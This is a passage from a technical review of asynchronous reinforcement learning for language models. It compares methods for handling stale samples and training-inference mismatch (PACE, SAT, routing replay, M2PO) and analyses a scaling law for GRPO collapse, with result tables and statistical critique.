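Here $v_t$ is the version that wrote token t of T, c is the learner's version when the response finishes, and j is its version when it trains on the response. Suppose version 10 writes the first half of a response and version 12 writes the rest. The learner is at version 12 when the response finishes and at version 17 when it trains on the response. The generation lag averages 1 and the waiting lag is 5, for a total of 6.

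Much of the waiting lag is avoidable. If the generator produces responses faster than the learner uses them, the pool fills up, and each update adds one to the lag of every response still waiting. The backlog doesn't speed up training, because the learner already has all the data it can use. It can also slow learning. When researchers, most of them at ByteDance, trained Qwen3-8B on maths with several limits on lag, higher limits, which allowed older data, slowed early progress, most clearly at a limit of 8.

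Discarding the oldest responses would shrink the backlog, but it would also change the mix of problems. In a test with a frozen model, the prompts it answered least accurately tended to have the oldest responses. When the researchers discarded responses by total lag, the training reward eventually rose above the synchronous run's, but the test score stayed below the synchronous run's, as one would expect if the remaining problems were easier. The link was weaker in DORA's logs, where prompts with one to three correct responses out of 16 had a mean lag of 0.99 steps, compared with 0.87 for prompts with 15 or 16.

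DORA adds that problems of medium difficulty carry the strongest training signal because their rewards vary most. With rewards of +1 and −1 and a pass rate p, the variance is 4p(1 − p), which necessarily peaks at p = 0.5. But GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which largely evens out the difference between prompts. A safer reason to keep hard problems is that a model learns nothing from prompts it always solves.

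The ByteDance group's method, PACE, decides separately how many responses to discard and which ones.

1. It compares the number of responses in the pool, N, with a target, N*. If N is larger, it aims to discard a share (N − N*)/N, smoothed over recent steps. With 200 responses and a target of 150, that share is 25%.
2. When new weights interrupt a response, the generator recalculates the probabilities of the text so far. PACE records the average absolute change in log-probability per token.
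3. Each response gets a score equal to its waiting lag plus F times its generation lag. F lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how the recorded change ranks among recent responses.
4. PACE discards the responses with the highest scores, and the learner draws more until it has a full batch.

F rises steeply around the median, from about 0.03 at the 30th percentile to about 0.97 at the 70th. A response with a waiting lag of 1 and a generation lag of 6 therefore scores 1.2 if the model has changed little on the response's text and 6.8 if it has changed a lot. A hard problem with a long response can survive as long as the current model still finds the text about as likely as before.

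The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, on six sets of competition problems. In the second task, the model could run code over several turns. M2PO is a training method that masks tokens whose importance ratios are outliers.

| Method | Maths, 8B model | Maths with code, 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.1 | 45.1 |
| Asynchronous, nothing discarded | 36.3 | 29.2 |
| M2PO | 38.8 | 39.1 |
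| PACE, scored by total lag | 39.2 | 45.8 |
| PACE, scored by weighted generation lag alone | 36.2 | 44.2 |
| PACE | 41.3 | 47.9 |

On plain maths, PACE recovers all the performance lost to asynchrony. The version that discards samples by total lag also does better than discarding nothing, despite its bias against hard problems. The table shows a gain of 4.95 points for PACE on this task, although the abstract reports 18.7%. The 18.7 matches the gain in points on the task with code, where the comparison is weaker because PACE had four GPUs for generation and the ordinary asynchronous run had two.

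Each score is the best from a run's first 300 steps, and the paper gives no error estimates. When the group varied the steepness of F, AIME 2024 scores ranged from 55.3 to 58.1, a difference they treat as unimportant. By that standard, PACE's lead of 0.2 points over synchronous training is too small to matter. A gap of 5 points averaged over six test sets is probably real.

A PACE step took 28.2 seconds, compared with 26.2 for an ordinary asynchronous step and 97.0 for a synchronous one, so PACE was 3.4 times as fast per step as synchronous training. The abstract reports 47.1% less GPU time for the same accuracy, which is a speed-up of 1.9 on equal hardware. The speed-ups may differ because the synchronous run needed fewer steps to reach its best score. They may also come from different runs, since the timings used six GPUs while the appendix lists 16 for the 8B model. Time to a given accuracy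 is the more useful measure for choosing a system.

### Different probabilities from the same weights

PACE and DORA both treat a sample with no lag as on-policy, but the generator and the learner calculate probabilities with different programs, so their results can differ even when the weights are the same. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces these differences mainly to rounding. A computer that rounds after every addition can get a different total when it adds the same numbers in a different order. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 257 rounds back down, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The two programs use different low-level routines, which may add numbers in different orders, and a generation engine may switch routines as responses enter and leave its batch.

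The generator and learner assign tokens similar probabilities on average, but individual tokens can differ greatly. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) compared the two using identical weights. In some batches, the largest difference in a token's probability reached 1.0, which means that one program gave the token a probability near 1 and the other gave it a probability near 0.

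*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this disagreement from the effect of updates by splitting the importance ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{learner}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{generator}}}=\frac{\pi_\theta^{\text{learner}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{learner}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{learner}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}^{\text{generator}}}$$

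Suppose the generator gave a token a probability of 0.20, the learner's program gives it 0.22 with the same old weights, and the current model gives it 0.33. The current probability is 1.65 times the generator's, which is a factor of 1.5 from updates times a factor of 1.1 from software. In a synchronous run, only the update factor starts at 1. Truncated importance sampling corrects for the software factor by weighting each token by it, up to a cap. This adjusts the probability of each token given the text before it, but not the probability of that earlier text.

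Researchers disagree about whether the software's share of the gap between generator and learner stays constant. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats that share as roughly fixed while the policy's lag grows with each update. The paper lists fixes for the software itself, such as routines whose results don't depend on batch size, and training in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding. Passing token numbers instead of text to the learner removes a separate error, in which the learner splits the text into different tokens than the generator produced.

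*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues instead that the mismatch arises from noisy gradients as the model changes. It proposes lowering the learning rate η when responses suddenly lengthen, and reports that this reduces the mismatch and works better than importance sampling. If the mismatch were purely a fixed rounding error, lowering the learning rate wouldn't reduce it. Both accounts could be partly right, because the same rounding error may change probabilities more in some states of the model than in others.

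### Replaying the generator's choice of experts

Rounding causes bigger problems in a mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small component called a router scores 128 subnetworks, or experts, for each token and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for eighth place, a tiny rounding difference can change which one receives the token, which may substantially change the layer's output.

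Ma and colleagues generated about 20 million tokens with this model and ran them through the training program with the same weights. About 10% of the routers chose different experts, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one of the 48 layers. The estimated KL divergence between the two programs was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model.

Their remedy, routing replay, records which experts the generator used for each token and makes the learner use the same ones. The learner still calculates how much weight each expert gets:

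$$g_i=\frac{I_i\,e^{z_i}}{\sum_j I_j\,e^{z_j}}$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if the generator used expert i and 0 otherwise, and $z_i$ is the learner's own score for it. The router can still learn, because the gradient passes through $z_i$. Replay halved the KL divergence to 0.00075 and made large disagreements about ten times rarer. The group reports that it also prevented collapses during training.

Replay requires moving a lot of data. With eight expert numbers in each of 48 layers, each token needs 384 numbers, so a 32,000-token response needs about 12 megabytes at one byte per number. Ma and colleagues report a slowdown of 3.45%. *Relax* (2026) measured a slowdown of 32% in verl but only 1.9% in its own system, which transfers the expert numbers while other work continues. In those runs replay cut the disagreement by about 38%, but the reward followed the same path with and without it, so a smaller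 mismatch doesn't guarantee better learning in a run that is already stable.

With older samples, replay can hide some of the real change in the policy along with the rounding noise. Training may have changed the learner's router since generation, but replay still sends each token to the old experts.

### Clipping by observed mismatch

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stale but Stable*, combined routing replay with a new clipping rule on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. The rule's name, Staleness-Adaptive Trust Region (SAT), suggests that it depends on a sample's age, but it actually uses the size of the token's log importance ratio, $d_t=\log\rho_t$. That includes both lag and software disagreement. In each batch, SAT finds the 90th percentile q of the absolute values of $d_t$. For tokens beyond it, SAT narrows PPO's clipping limit ε to

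$$\varepsilon_t=\frac{\varepsilon}{1+(d_t/q)^2}$$

SAT narrows the clipping range only on the side where the token's ratio already lies. Suppose ε = 0.2, q = 0.05 and a token's log ratio is 0.10, so its ratio is about 1.105. The upper limit falls from 1.2 to 1.04. A token with a positive advantage then no longer contributes to the update, though it would under ordinary PPO. Like PPO's clip, SAT doesn't limit the weight of bad responses that have become more likely.

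SAT takes the percentile within each batch, so it tightens the limit for up to a tenth of the tokens even when all the samples are fresh. It also doesn't necessarily become stricter as the samples age.

The experiments used η = 10⁻⁶ and sent new weights to the generator every 1 or 8 updates, settings the paper calls lag 1 and lag 8. These correspond to s = 1 and s = 8, but because generation overlaps with training, the samples have some lag even at s = 1. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that uses one ratio per response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. The table gives each run's best AIME24 score in per cent. The starting model scored 9.38.

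| Method | No replay, s = 1 | No replay, s = 8 | Replay, s = 1 | Replay, s = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.25 | 30.17 (later collapsed) | 31.83 | 29.58 |
| GRPO with SAT | 32.71 | 32.08 | 33.75 | 33.13 |
| GSPO | 32.25 | 31.46 (later collapsed) | 34.00 | 33.13 |
| GSPO with SAT | 34.17 | 32.71 | 35.83 | 34.79 |

The two best AIME24 scores, 35.83 and 34.79, differ by about a third of one problem, since the test has only 30. Yang and colleagues ran each setting once, picked the best checkpoint from evaluations made every five steps, and gave no confidence intervals. With 16 answers per problem, the standard error from sampling alone could be up to about 2 points. They say they averaged four such evaluations, which would halve that error but wouldn't account for variation between training runs.

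The pattern across the table is more convincing than any single pair. SAT scored higher in all eight matched comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.6 points. Refreshing every 8 updates scored lower than refreshing after every update in all eight, by 0.6 to 2.3 points. Older samples therefore appear to lower scores slightly here, even with the best method. Yang and colleagues don't report how much time the longer interval saved.

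Their logs also allow a rough comparison of the effects of lag and routing. Over the last quarter of training at s = 1, the average absolute log ratio per token was 0.0102 for GRPO without replay and 0.0055 with it. With replay on, raising s from 1 to 8 increased the average from 0.0055 to 0.0097 for GRPO and from 0.0057 to 0.0073 for GSPO. Matching the experts therefore reduced the mismatch by at least as much as seven extra updates between refreshes increased it.

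SAT's benefit with GSPO is harder to explain. A response's average log ratio can't exceed the average of its tokens' absolute log ratios, so a typical response's ratio stays within about 1% of 1. The clipping limit was 20%, and even after SAT narrows it, only extreme responses would reach it. The narrowed limit should therefore rarely have changed an update in the best-scoring run.

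## Ordinary GRPO pushed until it collapses

In the mixture-of-experts runs without routing replay, ordinary GRPO collapsed when the generator received new weights every 8 updates, though the same learning rate had worked when it received them after every update (s = 1). *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point where such failures begin. It trained small Llama models at three synchronisation intervals (s) and four learning rates (η), with no correction for old samples beyond GRPO's usual clip. Whether a run collapsed depended on the product s × η. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before failure depended on η and apparently not on s. Both patterns fit the results, but the grid of settings is coarse, and the numbers don't carry over to other set-ups.

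### The sweep

The models were Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a public set of competition problems, with a verifiable reward for the final answer. Each update used 8 responses to each of 256 prompts, with up to 4,096 tokens per response. Four A100 GPUs generated responses and four others trained the model. The learning rate stayed constant. All runs of a given model shared starting weights, data order and other settings.

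The group defined collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in the reward on training responses, and used accuracy on 5,000 separate problems as supporting evidence. They recorded the number of the first refresh after which the generator's responses showed the drop. Multiplying this number by s gives the collapse time in updates. The table lists the refresh numbers, with s × η in brackets, in units of 10⁻⁶. The refresh numbers were the same for both models.

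| Interval | η = 10⁻⁶ | η = 5 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 2 × 10⁻⁷ | η = 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 8 | 4 (8) | 8 (4) | stable (1.6) | stable (0.8) |
| s = 16 | 2 (16) | 4 (8) | 10 (3.2) | stable (1.6) |
| s = 32 | 1 (32) | 2 (16) | 5 (6.4) | 10 (3.2) |
| Collapse time, updates | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

### The stability boundary

Every run with s × η at or below 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ was stable, and every run at or above 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ collapsed. The group then trained the 3B model at s = 32 with four lower learning rates, from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 8 × 10⁻⁸, for about 1,400 updates. All four runs were stable, so the boundary at s = 32 lies between 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Song and colleagues conclude that the largest stable learning rate is roughly proportional to 1/s.

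The data constrain that law only loosely. The largest stable learning rate is between 2 and 5 × 10⁻⁷ at s = 8 and between 0.8 and 1 × 10⁻⁷ at s = 32, so quadrupling the interval lowered it by a factor of between 2 and 6.25. An exact inverse law predicts a factor of 4, but a dependence only slightly steeper than 1/√s would also fit.

The grid has no run at s = 1 either. At the two highest learning rates, every run collapsed at the same update regardless of its interval. This would also happen if those rates were too high for these models even with fresh samples. The evidence that old samples matter comes from the two lower rates, where runs with long intervals collapsed and runs with short ones didn't. *GAC* provides the missing control on a different model, Qwen3-1.7B, also trained on MATH. With ordinary GRPO, a synchronous run was stable, while runs at lags of 8, 16 and 32 all collapsed.

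Other groups have trained stably at much higher values of s × η. Piché and colleagues' alternating baseline, which used a different loss on a 7-billion-parameter model, was stable at 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, ten times the value at which the Llama runs failed. In AReaL's experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ordinary PPO lost little accuracy with lags of up to 7 updates at η = 2 × 10⁻⁵, so the lag times the learning rate reached 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. It isn't clear why the Llama runs failed at such a low value. The limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁶ therefore can't be assumed to apply to other models, though the trade-off between s and η may still hold for them.

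### How long an unstable run lasts

In all nine settings that collapsed, the collapse time multiplied by η is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Song and colleagues treat this as a budget of cumulative learning rate, which is the learning rate added up over all the updates so far:

$$t_{\text{collapse}}\approx\frac{3.2\times10^{-5}}{\eta}$$

At η = 10⁻⁶, a run with s = 8 collapsed at its fourth refresh and a run with s = 32 collapsed at its first. Both had made 32 updates when they collapsed.

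The group also trained Qwen3-8B at three learning rates and found a budget of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵. These runs support the dependence on η, but they don't show whether s matters because all of them used s = 16. The runs also used a different set of problems, so the larger budget may not be due to the model.

The exact agreement among the nine products is partly an effect of rounding. A collapse at the fourth refresh with s = 8 means that the model failed somewhere between updates 24 and 32. At s = 32, a collapse at the first refresh means only that it failed within the first 32 updates. Any true budget between 2.88 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ would produce the same table. If the time to collapse is inversely proportional to η at each interval, the results limit the differences between intervals to about 14%, which is a fairly strong result but less precise than nine identical products suggest.

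It also conflicts with *GAC*, whose first author also worked on the Llama study. At a fixed learning rate, the *GAC* runs collapsed at about update 220 with a lag of 8, 150 with a lag of 16 and 130 with a lag of 32. The longest time is 1.7 times the shortest, a far larger difference than the Llama table allows. *GAC* describes s as the number of updates by which the generating model trails the learner. This may be a constant lag rather than one that climbs and resets, but that alone wouldn't explain why the time to collapse depends on s. Song and colleagues' theory allows such a dependence in runs that are only just unstable, so the Qwen3-1.7B runs in *GAC* may have been closer to the stability boundary.

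Most settings used one random seed per model. The group repeated the 3B runs at s = 32 with two more seeds, and at each of the four original learning rates, all three seeds collapsed at the same refresh. Their average rewards before the collapse agreed to within 0.02. But collapse timing is coarsest at s = 32, so differences of up to 31 updates between seeds wouldn't show. At η = 2 × 10⁻⁷, all three runs also had a partial drop in reward one refresh before the recorded collapse. Counting that drop as the collapse would lower the product for those runs from 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.56 × 10⁻⁵.

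### A proposed mechanism

Song and colleagues explain both patterns with a chain of steps, some of which they prove and some of which they assume.

The chain starts from the distance between the learner and the generating copy. If $u_j$ is the step that the optimiser takes at update j, before multiplication by the learning rate, then after k updates without a refresh the two sets of weights differ by

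$$\theta_t-\theta_{t-k}=\eta\sum_{j=t-k}^{t-1}u_j$$

This is true by definition. With steps no larger than some U, the distance is at most kηU.

That distance distorts the gradient. The old copy writes different responses from those the current model would write, and GRPO computes its ratios and advantages relative to the old copy. Let $\delta_t$ be the difference between the average gradient on old samples and the average gradient on fresh ones. The group proves that

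$$\|\delta_t\|\;\le\;C\,U\,k\,\eta$$

where C is a constant. The proof assumes that gradients are bounded and that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the responses and the loss. Since k never exceeds s − 1, the limit on the distortion grows with s × η. It returns to zero at every refresh. However, the proof limits only the size of the distortion, and a distortion that pushed the model back towards the old copy would do no harm.

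The next step is therefore the assumption that the distortion pushes the model further in the direction it has already moved. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards can have this effect. Suppose the model has gone from solving a problem 10% of the time to 20% since the last refresh. With very large groups, the standard deviation would be 0.3 for the old copy and 0.4 for the current model. Dividing by 0.3 makes the update a third larger than it should be, which pushes the model further towards what it was already learning. The effect reverses on problems that the model solves more than half the time. It also vanishes in groups of two or three responses, and clipping works against it. The researchers acknowledge that the overall direction is an open question.

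To connect the feedback to a boundary, they use a simplified model of how well the updates agree in direction. Let $z_n$ measure this agreement in interval n, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement, and let

$$z_{n+1}=\Phi(\gamma z_n)$$

Here γ is proportional to the mean lag times η, and Φ is a curve that rises and levels off below 1, such as Φ(r) = r/√(1 + r²). With this Φ and γ = 0.8, an initial agreement of 0.5 falls to 0.37, then 0.28, and eventually to 0. With γ = 2, it climbs to 0.71, then 0.82, and settles near 0.87. The outcome changes at γ = 1, and because γ depends on the mean lag times η, s × η is roughly constant along this boundary. The group proves that such a threshold exists in the simplified model, but assumes that real GRPO training follows the model and that the direction of movement survives each refresh.

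The last step explains when collapse happens. Adam largely cancels out the size of each weight's gradient, so how far a weight moves depends mainly on η and how consistent its gradients are. Once the updates agree almost completely, the model moves at a steady speed v per unit of cumulative learning rate, whatever the interval. If collapse happens when the model gets a distance R from its starting point, beyond which the loss no longer guides it properly, then t = R/(vη). The group proves bounds on this time for a model that drifts steadily, but the steady drift and the existence of R are assumptions, and R/v = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ is fitted to the collapse times. In a stable run the steps mostly cancel, as in a random walk, and under further assumptions the group proves that moving a distance R takes at least on the order of 1/η² updates, compared with 1/η for steady drift.

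The table provides one check on this account. With the example curve for Φ, agreement would build up gradually above the boundary. A run at s × η = 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, at most 1.25 times the boundary, would reach an agreement of no more than 0.6, compared with about 0.95 at 8 × 10⁻⁶, so it would need at least one and a half times the cumulative learning rate to collapse. The recorded times allow a difference of no more than a third. For this account to hold, agreement would therefore have to jump to a high value as soon as a run crossed the boundary. Song and colleagues show that some curves produce such a jump, but not that GRPO's does. Also, one run had already collapsed by its first refresh, so the feedback can't have built up over several refreshes in that run.

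They haven't measured the individual links in the explanation. In their appendix, they propose comparing gradients from old and fresh samples at the same weights, tracking whether the optimiser's steps keep the same direction after a refresh, and measuring how far the model moves from its starting point. Until someone makes these measurements, the two patterns are better supported than the explanation.

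### Rising reward and late warnings

Lowering the learning rate can delay a collapse without preventing it. At s = 32, cutting η from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ moved the collapse from update 32 to update 320. A researcher who stopped the second run at update 300 would probably have judged the setting safe. At s = 16, a cut from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁷ took the run below the boundary, and it didn't collapse. The reward curve early in training doesn't distinguish these two cases, so it gives a practitioner little evidence about whether an uncorrected run will last. *Prosperity before Collapse*, which proposes M2PO, the masking method in the PACE comparison, treats the good early stretch as a sign that old samples can be as informative as fresh ones if training uses them properly, and it may be right about that.

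A run counts as stable only if it outlasts the point at which an unstable run with the same learning rate would fail. The predicted failure is at update 400 for η = 8 × 10⁻⁸ and at update 640 for η = 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the 1,400-update runs continue well past both. The group stopped its repeat runs with extra seeds at 500 updates, which is long enough to test the two higher learning rates (7 and 8 × 10⁻⁸) but not the two lower ones.

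A warning before the reward falls would be more useful. *GAC* proposes the cosine similarity between consecutive gradients:

$$c_t=\frac{g_t\cdot g_{t-1}}{\|g_t\|\,\|g_{t-1}\|}$$

It is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In *GAC*'s synchronous run it stayed near zero. At a lag of 8 it spiked around update 180, about 40 updates before the run collapsed, and at a lag of 16 it started rising around update 80, about 70 updates before the collapse. *GAC* calls this increase a leading indicator and probably a cause of the collapse.

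In the Llama runs, the cosine gave less warning of collapse. At s = 32 and η = 10⁻⁷, it fell to about 0.05 after the initial improvement in reward, and rose again only shortly before the collapse at update 320. All three seeds showed the same pattern. In the stable runs, the cosine also fell after the initial improvement and then stayed near zero, so stable and unstable runs can look much alike on this measure for much of training. An earlier version of the paper instead described the cosine as persistently high, and often near 1, in every run that collapsed, so the evidence on its behavior is less settled than either version suggests.

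Song and colleagues attribute the late warning to a difference between gradients and the steps Adam takes. Weights with large, noisy gradients dominate the cosine, but under Adam, weights with tiny gradients can move just as far. Suppose a group of weights contributes a millionth of the total gradient noise, and each weight's average gradient is ten times as large as its noise. Adam would move these weights in almost a straight line, but they would raise the cosine to only about 0.0001. These numbers are invented to show that such hidden drift is possible, and Song and colleagues don't claim to have observed it.

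A high cosine is therefore a reason to pause the run and investigate, but a low one doesn't show that the run is safe. The cosine of the steps Adam actually takes would measure the proposed drift more directly. The effective sample size of the importance weights could also serve as a warning sign, since Huang and colleagues found that its fall reliably predicts the rise in gradient variance during asynchronous training.

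### Choosing the interval and learning rate together

The practical advice is to calibrate s and η together. A team first runs a coarse sweep on its own model and data to find settings on both sides of the boundary, and estimates the collapse budget from several failed runs. If it later lengthens the interval, it lowers the learning rate in about the same proportion and checks the new setting over the full planned length of training.

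For one of these Llama models trained at s = 64, dividing the lower limit from the main grid, 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, by 64 gives η = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The narrower range found at s = 32 suggests that 4 × 10⁻⁸ might also be stable and that 5 × 10⁻⁸ would collapse at about update 640. Confirming that 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ is stable would require training past 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ / 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ = 1,280 updates, or about 2.6 million responses at 2,048 per update. Nobody has tested s = 64, so these figures extrapolate the law to twice the longest interval in the sweep.

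Under this rule, a longer interval may not save training time, though Song and colleagues didn't test this. If a model's progress depends on its cumulative learning rate, halving η doubles the number of updates it needs. A longer interval then saves time only if it shortens each update by a larger factor than the cut in η. In the earlier example with one 55-second response, moving from s = 1 to s = 2 reduced the time per update from 75 seconds to 50. If the longer interval also required half the learning rate, the model would need two updates, or 100 seconds, to make the progress that used to take 75. Beyond s = 2, the time per update stays at 50 seconds, so each further doubling of the interval, with η halved again, would roughly double the total training time.

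This applies only to runs near the boundary. A team that already uses a low learning rate for other reasons can lengthen the interval up to that boundary without destabilizing training. The Llama models, for example, were stable at η = 10⁻⁷ with an interval of either 8 or 16.

It is uncertain how far progress depends on cumulative learning rate. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) compared three rates over 80 steps of GRPO on GSM8K with a model of about 1 billion parameters. At η = 3 × 10⁻⁶, accuracy was 45.4% at the end and still climbing, while at 10⁻⁵ it had reached 52.6%. At 3 × 10⁻⁵, it reached 47.8% by step 30 and then fell to 37.2%. The run at 10⁻⁵ had a cumulative learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁴ after 80 steps, close to the 9 × 10⁻⁴ of the run at 3 × 10⁻⁵ after 30, but its accuracy was almost 5 points higher. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO,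 and DAPO* (2025) likewise found that a higher rate brought PPO to a given accuracy sooner but less steadily. Lower rates therefore slow learning, but halving η may not quite double the number of updates needed.

Old samples can also slow learning when η stays the same, which would further reduce the saving from a long interval. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* found this slowdown early in training with higher limits on lag. Methods that correct for old samples could preserve more of this saving if they raise the boundary, because a longer interval would then no longer require a lower learning rate.

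## Keeping importance weights under control on very old samples

Lowering the learning rate makes old samples safer to use, but it also slows learning. M2PO and VCPO deal with the extreme importance weights that old samples produce. M2PO leaves out the tokens whose probabilities have changed most. On maths problems, M2PO trained on samples at least 256 updates old did as well as ordinary GRPO trained on fresh data. VCPO takes a smaller step whenever a few responses dominate a batch. Its training stayed stable at lags of up to 128 updates, though lags beyond 10 saved no further time. Both methods make updates steadier but introduce some bias.

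### Bias and variance

Suppose the old policy gave a response a probability of 0.01 and the current policy gives it 0.2, so its importance weight is 20. Over many samples, the response appears once in a hundred and counts 20 times, so its average weight is the correct 0.2 and the estimate is unbiased. But a batch of eight misses the response 92% of the time. When it does appear once, it contributes 20/8 = 2.5, more than 12 times its proper share, so the estimate varies widely from batch to batch.

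Capping the weight at 8 reduces the swings, but the response then counts for only 0.08 on average. This error is a bias, so collecting more samples doesn't remove it. PPO's clip makes a similar trade-off, because it gives no gradient to some of the tokens whose probabilities have changed most.

### What ordinary clipping discards

Zheng, Zhao and Chen, who introduced M2PO in *Prosperity before Collapse*, tested the effect of sample age by storing each batch for a fixed number of updates before training on it once. Each training step made four updates, so their longest delay gave lags of 256 to 259 updates. During the first 256 updates, no samples were that old, so the learner trained on responses from the starting model.

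With ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, learning slowed and final accuracy fell as the delay increased from 0 to 256. At a delay of 256, training without the clip did better than clipped training for a while, and sometimes as well as training on fresh samples, before it collapsed. The researchers concluded that old samples still contain enough information to learn from, but that the clip discards too much of it.

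On Qwen2.5-32B, the clip removed only 1.22% of tokens at a lag of 256, compared with 0.05% when the samples were fresh. But it removes some kinds of tokens more than others. In 90 million tokens from the 7B run, those with ratios furthest from 1 also had the highest entropy, meaning the model was least certain what to write there. Words that often begin a step of reasoning, such as "First", "Thus" and "verify", were among those clipped most often. *BAPO* (2025) likewise found that GRPO clips more tokens as samples age, while entropy falls faster and training becomes less stable.

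The link with entropy is partly arithmetic. In a good response, PPO clips a token once its ratio passes 1.2. A token that started with a probability above 0.83 cannot reach that ratio, because its probability cannot exceed 1. The upper clip therefore only affects tokens the old policy was unsure of, whether or not they matter to the reasoning. Formatting marks and the words "user" and "assistant" were also among the most frequently clipped tokens. The early success of the unclipped runs is stronger evidence than the entropy link that clipping discards something useful.

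Removing the clip removes only one source of bias, although Zheng and colleagues also argue that the gradient without clipping is strictly unbiased. Per-token ratios don't correct for the probability of the preceding text, which may have changed a great deal after 256 updates.

### The second-moment constraint

M2PO stands for Second-Moment Trust Policy Optimization. It measures how far a batch has drifted by averaging the squared logarithms of the token ratios:

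$$\hat M_2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\log\rho_i)^2$$

The average logarithm of the importance weights estimates KL divergence, but it can be near zero even when token probabilities have changed a lot. If one token has doubled in probability and another has halved, their logarithms are +0.69 and −0.69, which average to zero. Averaging the squared logarithms avoids this cancellation and gives 0.48.

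M2PO decides which tokens to drop as follows.

1. It takes the tokens that PPO could clip, which are those from good responses that have become more likely and those from bad responses that have become less likely.
2. It computes $(\log\rho)^2$ for each and sorts them.
3. If the average exceeds 0.04, it drops the token with the largest value and recalculates. It repeats this until the average is 0.04 or less.
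4. The learner gives the dropped tokens no weight. All other tokens enter the update with their full importance ratios.

M2PO's limit of 0.04 on the average squared log-ratio corresponds to a typical ratio of about 1.22 or 0.82, since the square root of 0.04 is 0.2. That is close to PPO's usual clipping range, but M2PO applies the limit to the batch as a whole. Suppose 100 tokens from good responses include 98 with a ratio of 1.05, one with 1.5 and one with 10. The average squared log-ratio is 0.057, which is above the limit. Dropping the token at 10 lowers it to 0.004, so M2PO keeps the token at 1.5, whereas PPO would clip both.

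M2PO's rule doesn't limit the weight of any single token. If the probabilities of the other tokens in a batch of 1,000 have barely changed, a token with a ratio of 20 adds only 0.009 to the average and would stay in at 20 times its normal weight. Like PPO's clip, M2PO also never drops a token that has become more likely if it comes from a bad response.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the chi-square divergence, $E[(\rho-1)^2]$, is at most $R^2M_2$ if every ratio lies between $1/R$ and $R$. With $R = 5$ and $M_2 = 0.04$, the bound is 1. But M2PO doesn't keep the ratios within any such range, and it calculates $M_2$ from only some of the tokens, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this bound for a real batch.

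### M2PO at a lag of 256 updates

The experiments covered six models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, each trained for 4,000 updates at η = 10⁻⁶. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on eight sets of maths problems. "Fresh" means a lag of 0 to 3.

| Model | GRPO, fresh | GRPO, lag 256–259 | M2PO, lag 256–259 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.0 | 30.4 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2 | 22.5 | 25.3 |
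| Qwen3 4B | 50.7 | 40.1 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.3 | 45.7 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.6 | 46.7 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.6 | 47.0 | 52.6 |

On old samples, M2PO beats GRPO by 2.8 to 11.2 points. It also matches or exceeds GRPO on fresh samples for five of the six models, and trails by half a point on the sixth. A smaller test on programming problems had a similar result.

On the 32B model, M2PO dropped 0.06% of tokens on average, while GRPO clipped 1.22% at the same lag. On the 1.7B model, M2PO dropped 0.02% and GRPO clipped 0.66%. The 32B figures compare two methods, although the paper's abstract describes them as a fall over training.

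M2PO may suit the 1.7B model better than GRPO does, whatever the age of the data, so its 3.6-point lead over fresh GRPO on that model probably doesn't mean that old samples are better. Zheng and colleagues removed the difference in algorithm by comparing M2PO with itself on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at delays of 0, 32, 64, 128 and 256. Accuracy rose a little more slowly at first with older samples, but the runs ended at nearly the same level.

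The reported scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which the group selected using the same eight test sets. This makes every score somewhat too high and could hide a late collapse. It matters less for the 32B model, where M2PO's training reward kept pace with fresh GRPO's after a slow start.

GRPO itself also learned from these old samples, though less well. The product of the lag and the learning rate was about 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 80 times the value at which GRPO collapsed in Song and colleagues' runs, which used the same 3B Llama model. A constant lag may be less harmful than one that climbs and resets, or the 3B run may have collapsed after its best checkpoint. Either way, the boundary from the Llama sweep poorly predicts GRPO's results in this set-up. Several other methods, including AReaL's decoupled loss, broke down early on the 3B model at a lag of 256.

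M2PO adds almost no time to an update, since the whole loss calculation takes 0.065 seconds out of about 34. The experiments simulated old data without running an asynchronous system, so they provide no speed-up. The group justifies such long lags by pointing to agent tasks. If a software-repair episode and its tests take two hours and an update takes one minute, the samples are 120 updates old even without any time in a queue.

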